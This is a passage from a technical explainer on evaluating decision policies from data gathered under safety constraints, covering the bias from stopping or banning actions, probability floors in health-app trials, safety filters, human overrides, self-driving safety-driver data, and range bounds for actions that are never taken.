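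Suppose an operator runs the target policy in the two-action example for 1,000 decisions, but bans the dangerous action after it first occurs. It first occurs after about 100 decisions on average, so the ban covers about 90% of the run. The expected estimate is 0.1 × (−0.01) + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89, although the true value is −0.01.

Suppose the operator instead ends the run at the first dangerous action, however long that takes, and averages the rewards. A run of *N* decisions has an average reward of 1 − 101/*N*, and the mean of these averages over many runs is about −3.7. Stopping after the accident therefore leads to a large underestimate, whereas banning the action and continuing leads to a large overestimate.

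When the operator stops, every importance weight is 1 and each decision was sound when it was made. The average is still biased because 1/*N* can't be moved outside the expectation, since the number of rounds, *N*, is small in exactly the runs where the accident came early. Dividing by a fixed maximum number of rounds doesn't remove the bias, because it counts every round after the stop as a reward of zero. In the two-trial harm example, where the true rate is 10%, it changes the average estimate from 14.5% to 9.5%. Dividing by the expected number of rounds would be unbiased, but that number depends on the unknown harm rate.

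### Keeping a floor under the probabilities

The operator can remove the bias directly by making an action rare after a bad result instead of banning it. If the operator cuts the dangerous action to one in a thousand after the first accident, the estimate is unbiased again. The remaining 900 or so decisions include about 0.9 dangerous actions on average, compared with nine if the target policy had continued unchanged. The standard deviation of the estimate rises from about 0.32 to 0.95.

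A fixed floor also sets a minimum on total exposure. At a floor of 0.1, the operator should expect to use the action at least 100 times in 1,000 decisions, however bad the results are. Shrinking the floor over time reduces this exposure but lets the weights grow. In a simulation with three options, Hadad and colleagues used a floor of *t*^(−0.7)/3 in round *t*. Over 100,000 rounds, they observed a clearly worse option only about 50 times. By the end, the floor was about one in 9,500, so a single observation could have a weight of about 9,500.

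No floor is possible if the safety limit requires a ban after an accident. The evaluator can still get an unbiased estimate by reserving a number of initial rounds, chosen in advance, in which no result can trigger a ban. If the first accident must trigger a ban, only the first round can be reserved, as in the harm example.

### Valid intervals without exact unbiasedness

An unbiased estimate doesn't guarantee a valid confidence interval, one that contains the true value with at least the stated probability. In an example from Hadad and colleagues, two identical options are chosen with equal probability for the first half of an experiment, and the one that looks better then gets 90% of the remaining rounds. The importance-weighted estimates are unbiased but don't follow a bell curve.

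This happens because the noise in an option's estimate depends on how well the option happened to do in the first half. If the outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1, each weighted outcome has a variance of 2 in the first half. In the second half, the variance is 1.1 if the option looked better and 10 if it looked worse. Over *T* rounds, the estimate's variance is about 1.6/*T* if the option looked better and 6/*T* if it looked worse, and the estimates are a mix of the two cases. This problem can remain in long experiments even when the sampling probabilities are kept above a minimum.

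Hadad and colleagues correct it by giving less influence to rounds when the option was unlikely. In the simplest version, each round's importance-weighted outcome gets an extra weight equal to the square root of the option's probability, here 0.71, 0.95 or 0.32. Every round then contributes equally to the variance. The estimator has a small bias because it divides by the sum of these extra weights, which depends on the results. As the data grow, the bias vanishes and the usual interval becomes approximately valid.

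In their simulations, the adaptively weighted intervals had roughly the right coverage. An unbiased estimator without the extra weights had much larger errors and wider intervals. Simple averages often had the lowest mean squared error, but their standard intervals missed the true value far too often when the options were similar. The method requires known selection probabilities that don't shrink too fast and an experiment length fixed in advance. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) provides approximately valid intervals for experiments with contexts. It also allows exploration to fade but not to reach zero.

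An operator who may have to stop at any moment needs a stronger guarantee than a standard 95% confidence interval, which has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one planned time. If the operator computes a new interval after every trial, the chance that at least one misses is much higher, and the stop may come when the current interval is wrong. An anytime-valid interval limits the chance of ever missing the true value to 5%.

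There is a crude way to build one for the average of a single option with rewards between 0 and 1. The evaluator allows an error probability of δ/(*t*(*t* + 1)) at check *t*, and these probabilities add up to at most δ however many checks there are. The margin of error changes from

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2t}}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{\log\bigl(2t(t+1)/\delta\bigr)}{2t}}$$

After 1,000 observations with δ = 0.05, allowing data collection to stop at any time increases the confidence interval's half-width from 0.043 to 0.094.

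*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) develops such intervals for a target policy's value when another, adaptive policy collects the data. Its methods also cover values that change over time and the whole distribution of rewards, which is useful when the main worry is a rare large loss. If an accident ends the run, the interval is still valid, but the estimate at its center can be biased. The interval may be enough to decide whether to deploy a policy.

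### Trials that bound their probabilities

Some health researchers already set a minimum probability for each action. MiWaves is a phone app that aims to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decides whether to send a message suggesting, for example, an activity without cannabis. Its trial ran from March to May 2024 with 122 participants, each for 30 days. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) limits the probability of a message to between 0.2 and 0.8 at every decision.

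The limits cap the importance weight of a single decision at 5. Because weights multiply over a sequence, the data are still much better for estimating immediate effects than for evaluating a policy over a whole month. The drawback of the limits is that a participant will receive at least 12 messages on average in 60 decisions, even if the algorithm estimates that they don't help, though a phone message is only a small burden.

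The algorithm also changes its probabilities smoothly as its estimates change. Ordinary Thompson sampling can produce very different probabilities when researchers repeat the same study, and this instability makes standard confidence intervals unreliable. The MiWaves team chose a smooth rule partly to make analysis after the study easier.

Oralytics, an app that encourages tooth brushing, used similar limits in a trial with 79 participants in Los Angeles. The team kept the probabilities away from 0 and 1 so that later analyses would have enough statistical power, according to Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*. The system also recorded every probability. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used limits of 0.1 and 0.9 in simulations for the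 trial's design. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), which describes an app for physical activity, adds that such limits also stop the algorithm from locking itself into one policy.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Oralytics and MiWaves teams checked for probabilities outside the limits during their trials and found none. Both systems also had a fallback that sent a message with probability 0.5 if the algorithm could not choose, so even a software failure could produce usable random data.

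Adaptive data can still suggest effects that aren't there. In one situation, the Oralytics algorithm seemed to have learned that morning messages helped people who had been brushing poorly. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, reran the algorithm 500 times in a simulation where messages had no effect in that situation, and similar patterns appeared by chance. In some other situations, the evidence held up.

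Drug trials are less able to use probability floors. *Risk-inclusive Contextual Bandits for Early Phase Clinical Trials* (2025) simulates trials in which an algorithm assigns doses based on both their benefits and their harms, and a stopping criterion can end the trial. The algorithm had better safety results than random assignment, while ordinary Thompson sampling, which considered only benefits, had worse ones. Simple averages from such a trial could be biased by both the adaptive assignment and the stopping criterion. But the first 24 participants receive doses at random, so if the trial can't stop before then, importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate for each dose from those participants alone. With four doses, each estimate would rely on about six people.

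## Wrong cost estimates, safety overrides and unrecorded probabilities

A mistake about what actions do in the world can break a safety limit and still leave the estimate unbiased. Importance weighting is unbiased if the evaluator knows the action probabilities and no relevant action has a probability of zero, and the designer can control both conditions. Safety depends on the actions' effects, which someone has to learn. For example, the MiWaves team could guarantee that its message probabilities stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, because its own software set them, but it could not guarantee in advance that the messages would do no harm.

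### Wrong costs in SCOPE

SCOPE's cost guarantee can fail because the method learns costs from old data. For example, in a one-step problem, the target policy might choose between a mild action and a harsh action with equal probability. The mild action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.1, and the harsh action has a reward of 9 and a cost of 1. The target's value is 5 and its expected cost is 0.55, so with ε = 0.2 the cost limit is 0.66.

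Suppose the old data contain only a few harsh actions, which happened to do little damage, and the designer estimates a cost of 0.1 for both actions. Every policy then has the same estimated cost, so the limit has no effect and SCOPE uses the probabilities that give the most accurate estimate, 0.1 and 0.9. The importance weights are 5 and 5/9, and every decision gives a weighted reward of exactly 5. The estimate is perfect, but the true expected cost is 0.91. With correct costs, SCOPE would have taken the harsh action only 62% of the time.

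If the designer underestimates every cost by half, both sides of SCOPE's limit shrink equally, so the error cancels and the design stays the same. Under an absolute limit, the same error could allow twice the permitted harm.

As with estimated play rates, wrong estimates bias the result only if they cause an action that matters to be skipped. If the harsh action happened to return nothing in the old data, the designer might conclude its return is zero and let SCOPE skip it. The expected estimate would then be 0.5 instead of 5. Giving every action the target policy might take a small positive probability prevents this.

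Chen and colleagues acknowledge that too little old data can make the learned policy inaccurate, and they recommend on-policy evaluation as a backup, which always satisfies their limit. A less drastic option for one-step problems is to cap each action's probability:

$$b(a\mid x)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\pi(a\mid x)\quad\text{for every action } a$$

Multiplying each inequality by the action's cost and adding the results gives SCOPE's limit for any non-negative costs. In the example, the cap allows the harsh action 60% of the time. The variance per decision is 9.4, compared with 16 for the target policy and 8.2 for SCOPE with correct costs, so knowing the costs would have helped only slightly.

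The cap is much tighter over a sequence of actions because the ratios multiply. Over ten steps with ε = 0.2, no action's probability could be more than about 1.018 times its probability under the target policy. Like SCOPE's own limit, the cap does not protect against a target policy that is itself too dangerous.

### Why safe data make costs hard to learn

If an old controller has an accident in 1% of decisions, a record of 10,000 decisions contains about 100 accidents, and the standard error of the estimated accident rate is about 10% of the rate. If the accident rate is only 0.01%, the record contains one accident on average, and the standard error is as large as the rate. About 37% of such records contain no accidents. Ruling out a 1% accident rate for a new action at 95% confidence takes about 300 trials without an accident.

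*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for policies that are still being trained. Many safe learning methods estimate a feasibility function, which shows whether a policy starting from a given state will eventually break a safety constraint. The paper's example is the average of γ^*N*, where *N* is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a number just below 1. This average is 1 in a state that already violates the constraint and close to 0 if a violation is far off.

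Their first theorem concerns an estimate of this function from *K* independent runs. If *N* has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average relative error is at most

$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K}+\frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}$$

A safer policy takes longer to reach a violation, so μ rises. The second theorem shows that σ does not fall for states far from a violation. This requires that each step is at least as likely to bring the violation closer as not, and that the times taken by different stages of the approach are only weakly correlated. The error bound therefore grows as the policy gets safer. In this "safety paradox", greater safety leaves fewer violations to learn from, and the poorer estimates can then make the policy less safe.

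The paper illustrates this with a random walk. Suppose a violation is ten steps away. If each move goes toward it with probability 0.9, the walk takes 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If that probability is 0.6, the walk takes 50 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 35. (The variance formula printed in the paper gives larger values because it multiplies by the square of the distance instead of the distance.)

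A growing bound doesn't prove that the error grows. The bound's second term doesn't depend on the number of runs, although the actual error of an average of independent runs shrinks toward zero as runs are added. The experiments give more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues added a second policy, designed to find violations while staying close to the first. It starts collecting half of the data when the method classifies more than 95% of recent states as feasible. Importance weights correct approximately for the difference between the two policies.

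The team tested the method on 14 simulated navigation and movement tasks. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the samples late in training in nearly all the tasks. The second policy raised that share about tenfold in most tasks. In the four tasks where the team compared estimation errors, the errors clustered much more tightly around zero with the second policy. In one task, where a robot drives to a goal around hazards, the average number of violating steps per episode late in training fell from 0.61 to 0.09, with almost the same reward.

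Yang and colleagues designed this method for simulators, where extra violations cause no real damage. Using it on a real system would cause the harm that the safety limit is supposed to prevent.

### When the simulator is wrong

A designer who uses a simulator to choose a behavior policy may get the wrong policy if the simulator is inaccurate. The estimate from the real system is still unbiased, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel out of the importance weights. But its variance can be much higher than the designer expected.

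Suppose that the mild action leads to a state worth 1 and the harsh action to a state worth 9 in the simulator, but these values are reversed in the real system. A policy chosen using the simulator takes the harsh action 90% of the time, with a predicted variance of zero. In the real system, that policy's estimates still average 5, but their variance is about 178 per decision, eleven times the variance from running the target policy.

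The robust design by Chen, Luo and colleagues, described earlier, prepares for the plausible environment with the highest variance. To find that environment, it makes transitions more likely if they occur in episodes whose weighted total reward is far from the average. An optional penalty keeps the altered environment close to the original simulator. If the designer can't alter the simulator, the method reweights the simulator's episodes instead.

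One test compared every design in the environment that was worst for on-policy evaluation, and the robust design had lower variance than running the target policy. But the method has no safety limit, so a policy that is robust in this sense could still be very harmful.

### What a safety filter does to the estimate

If costs are uncertain, an operator may add a safety filter, or shield, which is a program or person that replaces an action judged unsafe before it is carried out. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that filters can in theory prevent every violation but often need a model of the system, a set of actions or states already known to be safe, or an outside supervisor. The filter in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) can replace an unsafe proposed action with a safe one. The filter in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action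 Effects* (2022) removes unsafe actions and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

In the two-action example, either filter makes the target take the ordinary action every time, so the average reward is 1. This is an unbiased estimate for the target and filter combined, and the right number if the operator will always keep the filter on. Without the filter, the target's average reward is −0.01. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar gap in experiments, where policies trained with a filter caused more safety violations than policies trained without one once the filter was removed.

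The log needs to show which action was carried out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) compares treating a filter as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy during learning. The same choice affects evaluation. If the log lists the target's proposals, the filter is effectively part of the environment. Every importance weight is then 1, the estimate is 1, and the average-weight check for missing actions doesn't detect a problem. If the log lists the actions carried out, the filter is part of the behavior policy. The ordinary action then has a weight of 0.99. The estimate of 0.99 is still wrong, but the check correctly shows that 1% of the target's probability is missing.

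A filter can also turn many proposals into the same action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. Suppose a filter raises every proposed fan speed below 40% to 40%. If the behavior policy proposes 40% with probability 0.3 and lower speeds with a total probability of 0.2, the fans run at 40% half the time, so the importance weight should use 0.5. Using 0.3 would make the weight two-thirds too large. Aliasing also means that the rewards don't show how bad the replaced proposals were, because a proposal of 10% gets the same reward as one of 39%.

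### Letting some unsafe actions through

To estimate the target's own value, the evaluator can have the filter let some dangerous proposals through at random. Suppose it allows 20% of them and the log records each decision. Ordinary actions have a weight of 1, dangerous actions that go ahead have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and replaced proposals have a weight of 0. The expected estimate is

$$0.99\times1+0.002\times5\times(-100)+0.008\times0=-0.01$$

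The filter now allows two accidents in a thousand decisions instead of none, while the target running alone would cause ten. The variance per decision is about 501, five times the target's. These weights depend only on the filter's probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the target's probabilities, which may be hard to extract from a complicated program.

In a sequential problem, an episode in which the filter allows three dangerous proposals has a weight of 125, and rewards after a replaced proposal have a weight of zero.

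Here too, an error can make data collection unsafe without biasing the estimate. If the filter fails to recognize a dangerous action and always allows it, the action does its full harm, but its weight of 1 is correct. The estimate is unbiased as long as the log contains the true probability that the filter allows each proposed action.

That probability may change during data collection. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its filter continuously from new data and reports a trade-off between safety and exploration. An evaluator using such a filter would need to log the current probability at each decision. If the filter began to block an action completely, it would bias the estimate in the same way as an operator banning an action after its first accident.

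### Human overrides

When a person acts as the filter, there is usually no probability to record. Suppose the dangerous action is harmless in four situations out of five and has a reward of −500 in the fifth, so its average is still −100. A supervisor can tell the situations apart, but the log doesn't record which one occurred. The supervisor allows the action in every harmless situation and in 10% of the harmful ones.

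Overall, the supervisor allows 82% of dangerous proposals. An evaluator who knows only this figure would weight each allowed proposal by 1/0.82, or about 1.22, and the estimate would average 0.87. The correct weights, 1 in harmless situations and 10 in harmful ones, would give an average of −0.01. But the evaluator can't calculate these weights, because the log doesn't show how many of the blocked proposals would have been harmful.

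Statisticians call this unobserved confounding, which occurs when information missing from the data affects both the decision and the outcome. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives two examples. A doctor who prescribes a drug using unrecorded information about patients can make the drug look more effective than it is, and a driver's unrecorded tiredness can make driving fast look like a good policy.

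*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) derives worst-case bounds on the target's value instead of a single estimate. In the supervisor example, suppose the evaluator assumes that the supervisor allows at least 10% of dangerous proposals in any situation. The correct weight for each allowed proposal is then between 1 and 10, and with enough data the target's value must lie between −0.01 and 0.89. This range includes the true value but doesn't show whether the policy is profitable. The paper also derives less pessimistic bounds for cases where hidden information affects only one decision, such as when an expert makes the first choice and staff then follow a standard procedure.

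Randomizing the override would solve the problem without recording what the supervisor knows. The supervisor could press a button to block an action, and a program could ignore one request in ten at random. Actions that go ahead after a request would get a weight of 10, and those without a request a weight of 1. The estimate would be unbiased however the supervisor decided when to press the button. But the program would allow some actions that the supervisor had just judged dangerous, which few operators would accept if lives were at stake.

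### Safety drivers in self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars often put a trained driver behind the wheel who can take over, so the crash record reflects the car and the driver together. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with a trained driver around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts. Simulations of what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over produced 29 more.

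The drivers' interventions also changed the types of collision in the record. Fourteen of the 18 actual contacts were rear-end collisions, and the simulations added only two more. One actual contact was at an angle, such as at a junction, and the simulations added 14 more. Five of the eight most severe events were simulated. A safety driver can brake to avoid a car pulling out ahead but can do little about one approaching from behind, so the actual record alone is misleading about what the software would do by itself.

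For each takeover, Waymo ran the same version of its software on the recorded sensor data and simulated the next few seconds. If the simulated path overlapped another road user's recorded path, Waymo used a model of human reactions to predict how that person would have responded. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Simulations of a few seconds are more believable than simulations of an entire trip, but they still depend on the reaction model, so the resulting estimate may still be biased. Schwall and colleagues call the simulations "informative, but not definitive".

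Human control can also cause accidents. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports at least two crashes in which a remote operator was driving, one into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade. Counting these crashes against the software would make it look worse than it is.

The number of takeovers is not a good substitute for the number of crashes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that the takeover rate does not measure safety, because safety also depends on how quickly and correctly the driver reacts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) adds that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car, even if its software hasn't changed.

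California has required companies to report these takeovers since 2014. According to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and the state proposed replacing them with other measures. The rules it adopted in April, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to begin testing with a safety driver and to provide data on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. Hard braking is easier to measure consistently than a driver's reason for taking over, but a driver who takes over early can prevent it too.

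## What can be estimated when dangerous actions are never taken

If a safety driver always brakes in time, nobody finds out what the car would have done. Similarly, when a hard limit forbids certain actions during data collection, the data don't show what those actions would have led to. Without outside knowledge, no estimator of the value of a target policy that takes those actions is unbiased. The evaluator can still estimate a different quantity, or add knowledge that the data don't contain.

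| Approach | What the evaluator learns | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the target | The value of a policy that takes only permitted actions | The restriction stays in force after deployment |
| Assume a reward model | The target's own value | The model also holds for forbidden actions |
| Report a range | Limits on the target's value | The assumed limits on rewards are right |
| Accept bias | The part of the value that comes from permitted actions | The missing part is small |
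| Use a simulator or closed test | The target's value in the test environment | The test environment resembles the real one |

### Evaluating a restricted policy

The evaluator can replace the target with a policy that obeys the limit. Sachdeva and colleagues do this by setting the probability of each missing action to zero and scaling up the rest. If *F*(*x*) is the target's total probability of forbidden actions in context *x*, the new policy takes each permitted action with probability

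$$\bar\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{1-F(x)}$$

Data collection has a nonzero chance of taking every action the restricted policy takes, so importance weighting gives an unbiased estimate of that policy's value. In the two-action example, the restricted policy always takes the ordinary action and has a value of 1, compared with −0.01 for the original target policy.

The evaluator has to rescale within each context. Dividing the usual estimate by the average weight over all contexts estimates a different quantity when there are several contexts. Suppose two contexts are equally common. In one, the target policy always takes a permitted action with a reward of 1. In the other, it takes a permitted action with a reward of 0 half the time and a forbidden action otherwise. The restricted policy is worth 0.5, but dividing by the average weight gives 0.5/0.75 = 0.67, because it gives less influence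 to the context with the forbidden action. If the target policy takes only forbidden actions in some context, rescaling in that context divides by zero, and the designer has to choose a fallback action.

As with a safety filter, this is the right value to estimate only if the restriction will stay in force after deployment.

Sachdeva and colleagues had mixed results when they used this approach to train policies on image classification and credit-card data. They created missing actions by setting probabilities below 1% to zero. The restricted policies performed poorly and gained the least from additional data, probably because the restriction often removed the best action. A ban that removes only harmful actions may hurt performance less. The approach also took extra computing time because the system had to work out which actions the old policy would have taken in every new context. An operator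 with an explicit list of forbidden actions can skip that step.

Their preferred method allows any policy that gives missing actions a total probability of at most κ, a limit chosen in advance. The bias is then at most κ times the largest possible magnitude of a missing reward. If a missing action could lose 100, guaranteeing a bias of at most 0.1 requires κ to be at most 0.001. The target policy in the two-action example gives the missing action ten times that probability. The method performed well on both datasets, but a policy it selects may still take forbidden actions once deployed.

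### When every available policy is safe

Engineers can also build the restriction into the choices a policy has. Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated four-rotor drone in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*. Their policy picks from a fixed table of controllers instead of setting the thrust directly. Each controller should keep the drone within a safe range of positions, speeds and angles, so a policy that picks badly should fly inefficiently but not dangerously.

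The experiment compared a trained policy, two versions of it that sometimes picked actions at random, and a policy that always picked actions at random. Each policy made 40 ten-second flights.

| Policy | Average total reward | Average number of controller switches | Unsafe flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | −1,873 | 27 | 0 |
| Trained, 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 0 |
| Trained, 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 0 |
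| Always random | −2,353 | 987 | 0 |

The largest pitch angle was also similar for all four, at 18 to 19 degrees. In this setting, a hard limit doesn't rule out an unbiased estimate, provided the target policy chooses from the same table. The random policy's data would satisfy the support condition for every such target, but the importance weights would multiply over hundreds of choices. Running the target itself is far better, since that is also safe.

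Forty flights without an accident are weak evidence of safety, because a policy that failed in 7% of flights would still get through forty without a failure about one time in twenty. The guarantee has to come from a mathematical proof, and the current one is incomplete. Tsai and colleagues prove that each controller, used alone, keeps the drone inside a safe region, but the shape of that region depends on the controller. When the drone switches controllers, it could be inside the first one's region but outside the next one's. Proving that a single region works for every controller in the table would complete the guarantee.

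### Learning about forbidden actions from permitted ones

Some evaluators need the value of the unrestricted target. They can get it if the rewards of permitted actions reveal the rewards of forbidden ones. In the linear version of SEPEC, Wan and colleagues describe each action *a* by a list of features φ(*a*) and assume that its average reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ. The target's value then depends only on its average features:

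$$V(\pi)=\Bigl(\sum_a\pi(a)\,\varphi(a)\Bigr)^{\top}\theta$$

The evaluator estimates θ by ordinary least squares and puts the result into this formula.

Suppose a cooling operator may reduce the fan speed or the water flow, but not both at once. The features record the two reductions, so the permitted actions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the forbidden one is (1, 1). The data show average savings of 3 for the fan reduction and 2 for the water reduction, which makes θ equal to (3, 2) and the predicted saving from the forbidden action 5. If the target takes the three actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, its estimated value is

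$$0.4\times3+0.4\times2+0.2\times5=3$$

If the linear model is right, this estimate is unbiased, although nobody has ever made both reductions together.

The permitted actions have to vary in the right directions. If the operator had only ever reduced the fan speed, by half or in full, the features would be (0.5, 0) and (1, 0), and the data would contain no information about the effect of water flow. Wan and colleagues therefore require the sampled features to span every direction. To evaluate a single target, it is enough that the target's average features are a linear combination of the sampled ones. For example, fan data alone could be used to evaluate a target whose only forbidden action was a deeper fan reduction, at (2, 0).

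The variance of the estimate depends on how far the evaluator extrapolates and no longer on how rarely the dangerous action occurs. If the noise variance is σ² and each permitted action is taken in half of *n* decisions, the variance of the estimate is 1.44σ²/*n*. If the forbidden action were at (10, 10), the variance would be 23σ²/*n*, or 16 times as large.

Old data also help more here than with importance weighting. Every observation improves the estimate of θ, so the designer can sample less in directions that the old data already cover well. In simulations with 100 actions and five features, Wan and colleagues found that satisfying the safety limit reduced accuracy very little. Their limit applies on average, as in the main version of SEPEC, but a designer could impose a hard limit by setting the forbidden actions' probabilities to zero. The problem stays convex, and it has a solution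 if the remaining actions span the necessary directions and can meet any other limits.

### When the model is wrong

Those simulations generated rewards from a linear model, so they could not show what happens when the model fails. In the cooling example, suppose that making both reductions overheats the servers, for a reward of −20 instead of 5. The target's true value is

$$0.4\times3+0.4\times2+0.2\times(-20)=-2$$

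and the estimate is still 3. The bias is 0.2 × 25 = 5. More data on the permitted actions would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number.

A linear model with two features always fits two actions perfectly, so this dataset cannot test the model. If the operator also permitted half of each reduction, the model would predict a saving of 2.5. A different result would show that the model is wrong, but a result of 2.5 would not rule out a sudden failure at the full reductions. Operators often forbid an action because they fear that kind of failure, and extrapolation is least reliable near such a threshold.

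Combining the reward model with importance weights doesn't help, because the weights correct only the model's errors on actions in the data. When Sachdeva and colleagues weakened their reward models by hiding some inputs, policies trained with a combined estimator became substantially worse, as did policies from the other methods that used a reward model.

*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) shows in general when this kind of extrapolation is justified. It studies the average effect of a treatment, such as a drug, that some groups of people never receive. Suppose the recorded information accounts for who gets the treatment. Then the data determine the average effect only if any two outcome patterns that the evaluator considers possible, and that match wherever data exist, also have the same overall average.

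Polynomials meet this condition because a polynomial's values over any interval determine its values everywhere, but a pattern that may change abruptly outside the data does not. Even when the condition holds, an accurate estimate can require a lot of data. In Cai and colleagues' guarantee, halving the permitted error multiplies the required sample size by at least 16, compared with four for an ordinary average.

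### Reporting a range

An evaluator who doesn't trust a model can report the range of values that the data allow. In the two-action example, the ordinary action contributes 0.99 to the target's value. If the dangerous action's reward is somewhere between −100 and 1, the value lies between

$$0.99+0.01\times(-100)=-0.01\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.99+0.01\times1=1.00$$

Statisticians call such limits Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The distance between them is the target policy's probability of taking the missing action times the range of that action's possible rewards, here 0.01 × 101 = 1.01. More data make the estimate of each bound more precise but don't bring the bounds closer together.

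The range is enough to decide whether to use the policy for an operator who will accept any policy that loses less than 0.05 per decision on average, but not for one who needs a profit.

A cautious developer can choose the policy with the highest lower bound on its value. Sachdeva and colleagues call this conservative extrapolation, because it assigns the worst possible reward to every action missing from the data. It would prevent the mistake in their earlier example, where a bad policy scored as well as a good one. In their experiments, though, using a fitted model to estimate the missing rewards usually produced better policies than conservative extrapolation did.

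### Narrowing the range with smoothness

A limit may forbid an action in some contexts and permit it in others. Khan and colleagues use the permitted contexts to narrow the range, by assuming that an action's average reward changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between contexts. If μ(*x*) is the action's average reward in context *x* and *d* measures distance, then in any forbidden context

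$$\max_{x'}\bigl[\mu(x')-L\,d(x,x')\bigr]\ \le\ \mu(x)\ \le\ \min_{x'}\bigl[\mu(x')+L\,d(x,x')\bigr]$$

where *x*′ runs over the contexts in which the data include the action.

Suppose an operator permits a low fan speed when it is 20°C outside but not when it is 25°C. It is 25°C in 40% of hours and 20°C in the rest. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the low speed's average reward at 20°C is 0.8. The target policy always uses the low speed. Without further assumptions, its value is between 0.48 and 0.88. If the average reward can change by at most 0.02 per degree, it is between 0.7 and 0.9 at 25°C. The target policy's value is then between 0.76 and 0.84, a range one-fifth as wide. If the operator also knows that warmer weather never improves the reward, the upper end falls to 0.80.

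This doesn't help if the limit forbids the action in every context, because then there is no permitted context to start from. Khan and colleagues mention other work that instead assumes smoothness across actions, so that data on one dose of a drug, for example, would narrow the range of possible effects of a slightly higher dose.

The limits are easy to compute. Khan and colleagues first write them as a large optimization problem with a constraint for every pair of contexts. They then prove that constraints between two forbidden contexts can be dropped, because going through a second forbidden context never gives a tighter limit than starting directly from a permitted one. This leaves the formula above, with rewards estimated from the data. But the estimated limits converge slowly. With five features per context, halving their typical error can take about 128 times as much data, compared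 with four times for limits that don't assume smoothness.

### Tests of the smoothness method

Khan and colleagues ran one experiment on an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, when the site chose featured articles at random. They imitated a more cautious policy by keeping only the visits consistent with it. This policy showed users who seemed unlikely to click only articles expected to do well. They then evaluated policies that applied this restriction to fewer users, which left between 4.3% and 16.8% of the data points without support.

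With *L* = 1, the ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than the Manski bounds, with the largest reduction when the fewest points lacked support. A fitted reward model used alone overestimated the policies' values. For larger *L*, the ranges consistently overlapped with the confidence intervals from the original random data.

As the samples from a yeast classification dataset grew, the fitted rewards changed faster than *L* = 1 allows, and usually faster than *L* = 2 allows, so those assumptions were probably false. With *L* = 3 and 10,000 observations, the range contained the true value, to within 0.01, in about 97% of trials. With 1,000 observations, it did so in only 65% of trials, and even the Manski bounds did so in only 75%, because the estimate of the supported part was still noisy.

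Data can show that *L* is too small but not that it is large enough, because rewards may change faster in the forbidden contexts. Khan and colleagues therefore suggest finding the largest *L* at which the decision stays the same and asking whether that value is plausible, rather than choosing one value in advance. For instance, one of the Yahoo policies was guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as *L* was no more than 0.5.

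Evaluation is easier when a limit makes an action gradually rarer as contexts become more dangerous but never bans it. Mou, Ding and colleagues (2023) study cases where importance weights have no upper limit in *Kernel-based off-policy estimation without overlap*, and use smoothness to fit the rewards. In one of their examples, the best achievable mean squared error shrinks as *n*^(−3/4) instead of 1/*n*, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 22 times as much data instead of 10 times. Khan and colleagues point out that this method still needs every action to have a positive probability.

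### Accepting bias to reduce error

Never taking an action can lower the mean squared error even when no safety limit rules the action out. In the two-action example, dropping the dangerous action gives a squared bias of 1 and no variance. Taking it once in a thousand decisions gives importance weighting a variance of about 1,001/*n* over *n* decisions. With fewer than about 1,000 decisions, never taking the action therefore gives the lower error, even though the estimate is always 0.99 for a policy worth −0.01.

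Douglas and colleagues derive a condition for keeping an action when rewards are 0 or 1. Let μ be the action's success rate in a context, *p* the context's frequency and *N* the number of decisions. Dropping the action adds at least (*p*πμ)² to the squared bias, where π is the target's probability of taking it. Keeping it with sampling probability *b* adds at most

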